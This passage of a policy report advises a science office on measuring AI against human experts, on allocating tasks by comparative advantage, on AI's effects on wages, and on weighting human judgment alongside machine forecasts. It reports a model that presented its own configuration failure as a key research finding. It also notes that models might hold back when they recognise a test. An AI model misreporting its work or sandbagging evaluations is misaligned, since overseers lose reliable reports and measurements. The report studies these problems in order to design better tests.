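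Their own test follows the six steps more closely. Specialists supplied 50 research calculations whose answers, as far as anyone knew, had never been public. The organisers asked for the hardest problems the specialists could devise and did not discard those AI could solve. One problem asks for the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole gives up information, in a four-dimensional setting. A researcher who had published on the five-dimensional version needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Two of the five AI agents used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

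GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, all of which Astra also solved. The gap is about 1.8 standard errors, so 50 problems are too few to show that Astra is better at physics.

No people sat the test, so nobody can calculate Astra's margin over them. The claim that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less is largely an estimate. The only human answers came from the specialists who set the problems, and those answers were less reliable than Astra's. Chandra and colleagues at first marked more of Astra's answers wrong than they did in the final count. After consulting the specialists, they found that Astra had been right in each of the several disputed cases and that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors. This is good evidence that Astra calculates at least as well as the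 best individuals in each speciality, and no physicist can work across nearly as many specialities.

Calculation comes late in research, though. Somebody first has to build a theory, find a good question to ask of it, and turn the question into a calculation. Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research because known techniques are enough to solve them. In their experience, which they couldn't quantify, agents that have to propose new problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, and are poor at switching from a problem that is too hard to an easier one that is equally interesting. Another weakness is that the test scored only final answers. *PHYRD* (2026), a test with 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on extending them, cautions that numerical agreement alone doesn't show that a physicist's argument is valid.

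Chandra and colleagues also ran the agents without web search, and scores barely changed on average. Many of the problems depend on formulas from published papers, so the models had apparently memorised much of the literature. Memorisation would also distort a test based on the science office's old proposals, because a model that remembers which projects succeeded would seem to have excellent judgment about funding. The office should use projects with unpublished results, or projects that finished after the model's training ended.

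Tests of this kind soon go out of date. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI left most of its research-level problems unsolved. As late as June 2026, a team of mathematicians found AI a useful but deeply flawed research assistant (Howlett, *AI Gets a C on Its Hardest Math Test Yet*). By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems.

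A benchmark can't show how far ahead of people any of the leading models is once they all score close to 100 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models, one of which scored under 3 per cent. Some benchmarks are also faulty. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert re-grading exposed broken evaluations. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list eight benchmarks examined by the research group Epoch AI, which verified one, found three flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

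Tasks from the office's own files avoid most of these faults and make it harder for a model to recognise a test. A puzzle in a well-known format doesn't look like ordinary work, and a model that notices the difference might try harder than usual or hold back. The office can mix test tasks into a normal week's requests and check whether the scores match the quality of the model's untested work.

### Forecasting

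Forecasting is closer to the council's job, because a forecaster has to commit to a judgment before anyone can check it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, lets bots enter its main contest for people, the Metaculus Cup, though they can't win prizes. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led with 661 points, the best person had 621, and AI held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, the first AI win, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

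A high rank in a public contest can be misleading because many of the entrants are a weak comparison group. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives the results of a bot that Metaculus entered in the spring 2026 Cup. It came 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3 per cent, but it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast most of the questions, which is below the middle. Everyone who beat it was in this smaller group, so the other thousand or so entrants mainly made its rank look better.

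Metaculus runs a stricter comparison called FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). This is a standardised margin of about 0.08, so neither side had a reliable lead. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026.

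A result this close to zero doesn't prove that the two teams are equally good. The figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so the contest could have missed a real lead of up to 6 points for either team. To show that the teams were within 2 points of each other, Metaculus would need roughly ten times as many questions.

The result also depends on which bots and people are compared. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A bot at this level is easy to obtain, since hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring round, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

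ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A reader of the institute's earlier release, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, objected that it was unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A median cancels out many individual errors, but an AI developer could also take the median of forecasts from many copies of a model.

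*The copier line* makes a more damaging criticism. On some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price on a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters on the leaderboard, 442 were less accurate than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. Matching superforecasters is less impressive if a forecaster could have done about as well by copying the price. The equivalent for the science office would be a list of proposals that still showed the previous reviewers' scores.

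### Whole pieces of work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the closest anyone has come to what the science office needs. Six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

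The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needs judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. A careful junior researcher would probably have caught this mistake, but Astra did not, even though it can solve almost any calculation a physicist sets it.

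*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, which included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered.

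No model passed any task, partly because of how the test was designed. Epoch had already removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers drop each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain, and coverage will stay near zero however good the models become. An office that runs the test every year should keep the tasks that models have mastered and count them as passes. It should also have people take the test, since an employee's first draft might fall short of 100 per cent too.

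Other results suggest that uneven ability is normal for AI. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human judges compared AI's work on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, with a paid professional's. In July 2026 the best model did at least as well as the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent when the test began. Model rankings also vary by field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks Astra first on Epoch's overall index but behind Fable 5.1 at software engineering. An office that looked only at overall scores could therefore choose the wrong model for its work.

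### Strategic ability

None of these tests directly measures strategic ability. Forecasting is one part of it, and prediction markets such as Kalshi test forecasting with real money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A gambler with no edge would have at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing this. Many people bet on these markets and only the winners talk about their results, but skill still seems a likelier explanation than luck. However, the skill involved is spotting wrong prices, which is very different from a strategic task such as holding a coalition of ministries together for five years.

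Games test planning and give quick feedback. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its base difficulty. But the game doesn't test persuasion, because the opponents follow fixed rules.

Real strategy is hard to test because results arrive slowly. Suppose the office gives the machine whole programmes to plan and negotiate. Each takes two years to show a result, and the office can run three at a time. The verdict in the earlier example changed at 25 results, and collecting that many here would take 18 years, by which time the machine would be long out of date.

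The office can get some evidence sooner by asking for dated predictions of intermediate events. A plan for a new laboratory might depend on a partner university signing by June and a rival ministry objecting in the autumn, and the office can score both predictions. It could also assign routine supplier contracts at random to the machine or to an experienced negotiator, and compare the terms after a few months. Neither method shows that the skill would carry over to slower and larger contests. A ministry also can't hire the world's best strategic groups as a comparison group. Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether machines have passed this threshold.

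### When graders know less than the machine

All these tests need graders who can tell a better answer from a worse one. Suppose the graders' answer key is wrong on 5 of 50 tasks. A machine that gets all 50 right scores 45. A council whose members learned from the same textbooks as the graders, and make the same five mistakes, scores 50. The standardised margin is −2.3, which the office would read as a reliable win for the council, although the machine was right every time the two disagreed. The problem grows as machines improve, because a growing share of their apparent mistakes are the graders' own.

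Chandra and colleagues avoided this trap because they rechecked answers they had marked wrong, and because physicists can redo a calculation. The office can copy the recheck by sending each machine answer that differs from the answer key to new graders, who see both answers without knowing which is which. It should also send them a sample of the answers that match, since rechecking only the answers marked wrong can't lower the machine's score.

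Mathematicians have a better solution, which is to have the machine write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody then has to be as clever as the machine to know that the proof is correct. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. People do have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that takes far less work than following the whole argument. This method doesn't work for claims that can't be stated in Lean, such as "this country should fund more battery research."

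For questions like that, graders have to rely on their own opinion of the reasoning. A machine that is better at persuading than at choosing projects would do well on such a test. Another machine could do the grading, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Human graders may also have too much to read. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

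The office can instead wait and grade the outcomes. Each year the machine and the council would seal their recommendations on current proposals. Years later, the graders would only have to judge whether a project had worked, which is much easier than predicting whether it would. Rejected projects have no outcomes to grade, so the office could fund some borderline proposals by lottery to give both sides' choices a trial. The first results might arrive around the year-five review if the office starts sealing recommendations in year one.

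### Which thresholds machines have passed

By December 2026 machines had passed some versions of the threshold and not others:

| Comparison group | Tasks | Where machines stand |
|---|---|---|
| The best individual specialist | Well-defined calculations in theoretical physics | Probably ahead |
| Everyone who has tried | Particular famous problems in mathematics | Ahead on those they solved; coverage unknown |
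| Typical entrants in a public contest | Forecasting | Ahead |
| A team of ten professionals | Forecasting | No reliable lead on either side |
| A competent employee | Open-ended research work | Behind on most tasks |
| The best human groups | Strategic action | Untested |
| Large groups of experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Behind |

The last row is Genewein and colleagues' threshold for superintelligence. Machines also fall short of Good's and Bostrom's older definitions, because a machine that trails a competent employee at open-ended research can't be far ahead of the best individuals at it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a lower threshold, which is being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He considers Fable 5.2 "almost" there, though it still falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

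Some of these verdicts may be out of date within a year. In forecasting, the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in just over a year. A single review in year five would catch such a change far too late, so the office should repeat its test every year on new tasks and record the date and the machine's version with each result.

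## Working out what people should still do

The tests show who is better at a task, but who should do it also depends on what else the staff and computers could be doing, because an office has limited staff hours and computing time.

### Ricardo's arithmetic

A party has an absolute advantage in a task if it gets more from the same input than another party does. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other output to do the task, so even a party that is worse at everything can have one. People often say "comparative advantage" when they mean absolute advantage. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes human comparative advantage as retreating into shrinking domains, but most of the work left in those domains, such as checking machines' output and coping with situations nobody has mapped, is work that people may still do better. When an office keeps people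 on research because of their "comparative advantage in research", it usually means that they are better at it, which stops being a reason once a machine is better.

The economist David Ricardo used the distinction between absolute and comparative advantage to explain trade between countries, and it also applies to an office with an AI. Suppose an AI can do either 100 analyses of research results or 50 interviews with scientists in an hour of computing (a compute-hour), while a person can do either 1 analysis or 5 interviews in an hour. The AI has the absolute advantage in both tasks. But it gives up 2 analyses for each interview, while the person gives up only 0.2. People therefore have the comparative advantage in interviewing, and the AI has it in analysis.

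Say the office has 10 compute-hours and 100 staff hours, and needs to do 500 interviews. If the AI does the interviews, they take all 10 compute-hours, and the staff complete 100 analyses. If the staff do the interviews instead, the AI completes 1,000 analyses.

The same numbers also limit pay. A person who interviews for an hour saves a tenth of a compute-hour. If compute costs $1,000 an hour, the office gains by hiring that person at any wage below $100 an hour. If compute costs $10 an hour, the limit is $1. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases.

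This ceiling assumes that the AI uses no compute to work with the person. If the AI uses 0.1 compute-hours per human hour to brief the interviewer and correct the transcripts, it uses all the compute that the person saves, and the gain is zero at any price of compute.

The need for human checking can also raise the pay at which people remain competitive with AI. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, assume that a firm gives a task to AI only if compute plus human review and correction costs no more than having a person do it. Suppose the AI's interviews need half an hour of human checking for every human hour they replace. At $1,000 per compute-hour, replacing an hour of human work costs $100 plus half an hour's pay at the same rate, so the most a person can earn per hour before AI becomes cheaper rises from $100 to $200.

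### Whether scarce compute protects wages

Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024) that Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage could keep most people in well-paid work even if AI were better at everything. Compute is always finite, so using it for one job takes it away from another. In his example, an hour of medical work is worth $1,000 when AI does it and $200 when a human doctor does, but the same compute would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. The AI should therefore do the engineering and leave the patient to the human, although it is five times better at medicine. Smith thinks this would hold even if compute became cheap, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI and the cost of diverting it to medicine would keep rising.

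Many readers thought Smith was promising good jobs for everyone. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had only said this was possible, and that it depends on some constraint that applies to AI but not to people. He now presents the essay as an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much land and energy.

Compute is still scarce by one measure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, while the world has more than three billion workers. Efficient open models, however, would allow billions of agents. Epoch also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Genewein and colleagues use a more conservative factor of four. At that rate, a $1 billion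 workload would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, and the interviewer's $100 ceiling would fall to $25 after one year and about 40 cents after four. Interviewing may get cheaper more slowly than maths, and Genewein and colleagues note that much useful work might require larger and more expensive models.

When the ceiling on wages falls in dollars, workers lose less than the drop suggests, because the things AI makes get cheaper too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which AI can do every kind of work, given enough compute, and compute grows without limit. In that economy, a person whose work AI also does earns the value of the compute needed to replace them in whichever of their tasks would take the most compute.

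Suppose the office produces reports that each need one analysis and one interview. The AI alone needs 0.03 compute-hours per report. An hour of human interviewing saves 0.1 compute-hours, enough for 3.3 more reports, so 100 staff hours add about 333. With 5 compute-hours, the office produces 500 reports, and the staff account for two thirds of them. With 1,000 compute-hours, it produces about 33,700, and the staff still add 333, which is now 1 per cent of the total. Similarly, in Restrepo's model, wages settle at a positive level while labour's share of income goes to zero.

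The example also shows why people and AI don't each keep a job to themselves. With 5 compute-hours, the staff do all the interviews and the AI does all the analyses, but with 1,000 the staff can't interview fast enough, so the AI has to interview too. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if holding it fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the work's value rise without limit, and he shows that machines eventually take on all such work. Other work, which he calls supplementary, can stay fixed while the economy grows, and people may keep some of it to themselves. He suggests it could include hospitality, crafts and judging court cases. But the work people keep to themselves pays less than the cost of the compute that could do it, since otherwise machines would take it over.

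Without any AI, the staff could produce only 83 reports in their 100 hours, so they gain fourfold from working alongside it. Restrepo proves more generally that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If they did, some workers could form a zone without AI, produce as they used to, and earn more.

People could still lose most of that fourfold gain. If the AI improved at interviewing until it could do 500 interviews per compute-hour, it would be 100 times as productive as a person at both jobs, and neither would have a comparative advantage. An hour of human work would then add 0.83 reports, the same number the person could produce without AI.

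### What else is scarce

The zone without AI would need land, energy and materials. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for these resources, although he expects AI to help expand their supply.

Competition for those resources is central to Barnett's (2025) argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He points out that comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but not that a person's gain is enough to live on. *Why I’m worried about job loss* adds that comparative advantage doesn't show how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

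Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ

*Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output. AI that can replace any worker counts as extra labour. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent on labour, *a*, is 0.6 and the exponent on capital, *b*, is 0.4. Ten times as much labour with the same capital cuts the wage by 60 per cent. If capital also grows tenfold, the wage doesn't change. But if production also needs land, which nobody can make more of, *b* might be only 0.3. Growing labour and capital tenfold would then cut the wage by about 21 per cent, unless technology improved enough to make up for it.

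Barnett thinks better technology could keep wages up for many years, but he expects scarcity to outweigh this eventually because technology has physical limits. Even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In a human economy, wages can't stay below the cost of food for long, because workers would die and labour would become scarcer. If AI can replace workers, wages can fall to the cost of running the AI, which may be less than the cost of food. He guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

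Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes two countries that make hot dogs and buns. Trade saves the more productive country 1 hour of labour in 26 and the other country 5 hours in 50. Yudkowsky accepts this arithmetic but says it depends on everyone's labour continuing to exist. That wasn't true of horses after cars arrived, because it isn't always profitable to feed a horse enough hay to live on. A superintelligence that didn't care about people could likewise gain more by taking their land and sunlight than by trading with them.

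Smith also discusses horses, and agrees that AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food, but he expects governments to prevent this. He and Yudkowsky agree about what Ricardo's theory implies, but disagree about whether people will have the power to protect the resources they live on.

Low wages need not mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people have other income, such as returns on investments. Such income helps only people who own assets or receive a share from those who do. People whose work nobody needs also lose bargaining power.

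### How suddenly pay could fall

In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says that AI will probably raise wages until automation reaches some threshold, and then wages will suddenly collapse. Smith summarises a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh that shows why. As long as a few tasks still need people, machines make human work more valuable, and wages can rise enormously. Once machines take over the last task, people become a poor substitute for them, and wages drop sharply, though not to zero.

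Restrepo finds sudden drops in wages only if the speed of automation depends on progress in algorithms. In that case, compute is already plentiful, so firms automate each task as soon as they know how. If compute is scarce, they automate gradually and wages follow a smooth path. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, call this one of his most useful extensions. A smooth decline would give planners some warning, but a sudden drop could happen between two annual reviews.

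*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to labour income as automation nears completion. In the model, AI shrinks the set of tasks that need people, but it can also make people more productive at the tasks that remain. Labour income depends on which effect is stronger and on how productive the rest of the economy is.

Payroll data don't yet show which of these models is right. Esposito and Zhang looked at job creation and losses through the first quarter of 2026 and found no difference between industries more and less exposed to language models. Their own model predicts this result if firms adopt AI slowly, but they point out that the data would look the same if AI had no effect. In their model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent, while the same gain spread over seven years cuts them by only a quarter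 of a per cent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) advises policymakers to prepare for a wide range of outcomes by collecting better data and piloting wage insurance and training programmes, which seems wiser than planning around one model.

### When people work in teams

Ricardo's example compares one hour of work with another, but most people work in organisations. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a Google DeepMind paper, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model how good AI has to be to outcompete organisations of people. Their numbers are invented, and they stress that the results follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

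They distinguish competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work with others. Competence sets how much each worker produces in a team of a given size, while coordination determines how well output holds up as the team grows.

In their main example, every product needs both coding and writing. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, written (9,1), and a writer scores (1,9). To find a team's competence, they average its members' scores for each skill and take the harmonic mean of the two averages:

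*competence* = 2 ÷ (1/*average coding* + 1/*average writing*)

This formula gives most weight to the weaker skill. The coder and the writer each score 1.8 alone. Together they average (5,5), so they score 5. An AI at (4,4) scores 4, which beats each person but not the pair. An AI at (6,6) scores 6, which beats the pair too. Imas and colleagues call the gain from combining different skills "mosaic intelligence". Copies of one AI don't get this gain, because they have the same strengths and weaknesses.

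The pair may still find work when the AI is at (6,6). If people and AI coordinate equally well, each person in the pair produces five sixths as much as one copy of the AI. Applying Ricardo's wage ceiling to the team, a firm would still hire them if each cost less than five sixths of the price of running a copy.

Coordination determines the best size for a team. Larger teams can divide the work more finely, but their members lose more time and information in passing it on. If *c* is the members' average coordination score, output per worker peaks at this size:

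*best size* = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

Coders and writers score 0.75 on coordination, so their best team has six members. Two teams of six together produce 165 units, while one team of twelve produces 159. Coordinators score 1 on each of the two tasks and 0.97 on coordination. They look like the weakest workers on any individual test, but without AI they earn almost ten times what they would get by not working, because they make everyone else more productive. If a team's average coordination exceeds 1, the formula no longer applies, and output per worker keeps rising however large the team becomes.

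Imas and colleagues use these two abilities to define four regimes:

- **Minimal AGI** at least matches the average person working alone, in both competence and coordination. It doesn't beat the best person at every task, and its coordination is below 1.
- **Supercompetent AI** beats everyone at every task, but its coordination is no higher than 1.
- **Supercooperative AI** has coordination above 1 but doesn't beat the best person at every task.
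- **Artificial superintelligence** beats everyone at every task and at coordination, and its coordination is above 1.

The calculation covers wages and jobs for six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Running one copy of the AI costs 1, and a person who doesn't work gets 0.25. Firms sell in two markets, one that can absorb almost any amount and a niche one with limited demand.

| Regime | AI's score on each task | AI's coordination | Coders' and writers' wage | Coordinators' wage | People employed |
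|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 4.15 | 2.41 | All 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 2.90 | 1.30 | All 14 |
| Supercompetent | 12 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.48 | All 14 |
| Supercooperative | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 12 specialists and about 1 coordinator |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 specialists |

The minimal AGI is slightly less competent than a lone coder, yet it cuts coders' pay by 30 per cent. Firms can run as many copies of it as they like, which increases supply and lowers the price of what coders help to make. The supercooperative AI is no better at coding or writing than the minimal AGI, but it reduces coders' pay about as much as the supercompetent AI does. Under superintelligence, all coders and writers have jobs but earn barely more than they would by not working. Imas and colleagues describe an AI just past the threshold and don't consider what happens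 to jobs if it improves further.

The general version of the model represents each person's abilities as a point in space. The convex hull of these points is the smallest shape without dents or gaps that contains them all, and it includes every average profile a human team could have. A minimal AGI lies inside the hull. A superintelligence dominates the hull, meaning it exceeds every such average in every ability. Because an average can't be higher than the best member's score, this is equivalent to beating the best person at each ability separately.

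The general definition doesn't quite match the one in the example. An AI that scores (10,10) with coordination of 0.98 beats everyone at everything, so it is superintelligent under the general definition. In the example it is only supercompetent, because its coordination is below 1.

Neither version shows when AI overtakes human organisations. An AI at (6,6) with average human coordination would produce over a quarter more per worker than the best team the fourteen people could form. In the example, it would still count as minimal AGI, because the coder is better at coding and the writer is better at writing. An office that wants to know whether its teams are still competitive should compare their output with the AI's instead of relying on the label.

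People can lose their jobs gradually or all at once. To show this, Imas and colleagues raise what people get by not working to 1, the same as the cost of running a copy of the AI. In the gradual case, people and AI work in the same firm. As the AI's task scores rise from 3 to about 3.3 and its coordination stays at 0.96, the number of specialists in the firm falls steadily from 4.6 to zero.

In the sudden case, people and AI end up in separate firms. The AI's coding and writing skills stay at (4,4), where it loses to the coder and writer if both sides coordinate equally well. When its coordination reaches about 0.85, firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed only by people, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs, even though tests of the AI's coding and writing would have shown no change.

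Wages also depend on how firms respond to AI. Imas and colleagues separate the direct effect of better technology on pay from the effect of firms changing their size and mix of workers. In one of their simulations, AI progress would steadily lower coordinators' pay if firms stayed as they were. But firms grow, which makes coordination more valuable, so coordinators' pay rises at first and then falls.

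Current AI seems far from coordinating without limit. Imas and colleagues cite estimates implying that doubling the number of AI agents raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent, although these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. The science office could add a similar measurement to its annual tests by giving the same large task to one, two, four and eight copies of an AI, each with the same amount of compute.

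### Assigning the tasks in the science plan

The office can use Ricardo's logic without knowing which wage model is right. It should start with individual tasks, since most jobs combine work that suits people with work that suits machines. For each task it needs four numbers, measured on a sample of real cases:

- *h*, the staff hours needed if people do the task
- *v*, the staff hours needed to check and correct the work if the AI does it
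- *k*, the compute-hours the AI needs to do it acceptably, including failed attempts
- *m*, the compute-hours the AI spends on briefing and helping people if they do it

Leaving the task to people uses *h* − *v* extra staff hours and saves *k* − *m* compute-hours, so it saves (*k* − *m*)/(*h* − *v*) compute-hours per extra staff hour. The figures below are invented, and the interview row matches the earlier example.

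| Task | *h* | *v* | *k* | *m* | Compute-hours saved per staff hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a programme's results | 40 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Draft budget scenarios | 80 | 8 | 2.4 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Interview a laboratory's staff | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Check a proposal for faked data | 10 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Agree terms with a partner university | 60 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 0.25 |

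The office has already committed to paying its present staff, so it should give them the task with the highest ratio first and work down the list until their hours run out. They would negotiate with the university first, then check for faked data. The AI can spot faked data cheaply, but people still have to spend six hours on each proposal it checks, so handing the task over frees only four hours per proposal.

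New posts need a stricter test, because the office could spend the money on compute instead. If a staff hour costs $60 and a compute-hour costs $1,000, a new employee has to save at least 0.06 compute-hours per hour worked. The last three tasks pass. If the cost of AI work falls by a factor of four in a year, the cut-off rises to 0.24 and only the negotiation passes. After another year at that rate, none of the tasks pass. If the office can't buy more compute at any price, it should value compute by its best alternative use instead of its market price, as in Smith's doctor example.

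A single number for *k* makes sense only if the AI has done the task acceptably at least some of the time. Nobody has shown this for long negotiations or for holding a coalition of ministries together, so those strategy tasks should stay with people until a trial produces a figure. The office can still try the AI on smaller pieces, such as drafting an opening offer. In research, choosing questions and deciding which findings matter are the tasks most likely to have a high ratio, because current models are weak at both and people have to correct much of what they produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* suggests looking for lasting human work in checking AI's output, deciding what it should aim for, and handling situations with no known odds. It ranks checking as the most exposed to automation and calls people's advantage in even the last of these provisional.

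The office should then test whole projects, because rating each task separately misses the gains from combining skills. It could give similar projects to a team of people, a group of AI copies and a mixed team, and compare the cost of acceptable results. If the mixed team does best, people's roles will probably shrink gradually as AI improves. If an all-human or all-AI team does best, the office should prepare for a sudden switch and repeat the comparison more than once a year.

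The minister makes the decision in year five because the law gives the minister that authority, not because leaving it to a person saves compute, so it doesn't belong on this list. Whether a human opinion would make a recommendation more accurate is also separate from whether it would save compute.

Doctoral places are harder to assign, because the office pays for them years before anyone does the work. If the cost of AI work falls by a factor of four each year, it will fall by a factor of 256 between a student's start in year two and graduation in year six. The office should therefore judge a place using its estimate of AI costs in year six and later. In Restrepo's model of science, scientists and compute contribute to the same total, so funding doctoral places and funding compute are two ways to buy the same progress. He also finds that a country behind the scientific frontier should give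 science a larger share of its compute at first than in the long run.

That model leaves out the cost of rebuilding a profession. Smith imagines AI taking over medicine for ten years, then moving to more valuable work after medical schools have declined. A research field could lose its teachers in the same way. The office could guard against this by funding a small minimum number of places in every field and approving any others one year at a time, based on the latest ratios.

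## Deciding when human judgment still improves a decision

An adviser who is less accurate than a machine can still improve the machine's answer if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the science office wants to know what its new laboratory will cost, and the machine's estimates are usually closer to the final bill than the council's. If the machine tends to misjudge building delays and the council tends to misjudge equipment prices, some average of the two estimates will be closer still.

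### The best weight for a weaker adviser

Write *h* for the typical size of the human error (its standard deviation), *a* for the typical size of the AI's, and *r* for the correlation between the two. The correlation is 1 if both sides always err together in proportion, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Assume that neither side is biased, so that each is as likely to be too high as too low. If the human estimate gets a weight of *w* and the machine's gets the rest, the average squared error of the combination (its error variance) is:

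*w*²*h*² + (1 − *w*)²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*

The last term is the part that comes from erring together. To find the weight with the lowest variance, take the derivative with respect to *w*, halve it and set it to zero:

*wh*² − (1 − *w*)*a*² + (1 − 2*w*)*rah* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best human weight:

*w* = (*a*² − *rah*) ÷ (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*)

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain. The weight falls to zero when *r* = *a*/*h*. If the council's errors are typically twice as large as the machine's (*h* = 2, *a* = 1), that happens at a correlation of 0.5:

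| Correlation of errors | Best human weight | Error variance compared with the machine alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% lower |
| 0.3 | about 10% | 4% lower |
| 0.5 | 0 | The same |
| 0.7 | −18% | 7% lower |

The negative weight in the last row means that the council's opinion is useful as a sign of which way the machine has erred. Suppose the machine's estimate for the laboratory is $100 million and the council's is $110 million. When errors are this highly correlated, the council mostly makes the same mistakes as the machine, but larger ones. If the council's estimate is above the machine's, both are probably too high, so the best estimate is lower than either, at about $98 million.

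Few offices should act on a negative weight, because it is hard to estimate. If the office has 30 past cases and finds a correlation of 0.5, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73, and the best human weight anywhere from 15 per cent to minus 22 per cent. Forecasters usually replace negative weights with zero. Radchenko and colleagues found that this often helps by making the weights more stable, although zero is an arbitrary cut-off and another can do better.

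The formula also shows why a second machine may be a poor substitute for a person. If the second machine's errors are only 10 per cent larger than the first's but have a correlation of 0.9 with them, adding it lowers the variance by less than 0.1 per cent. Adding a council that is half as accurate as the first machine but errs independently lowers it by 20 per cent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point about groups of forecasters.

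### Why people get their own weight wrong

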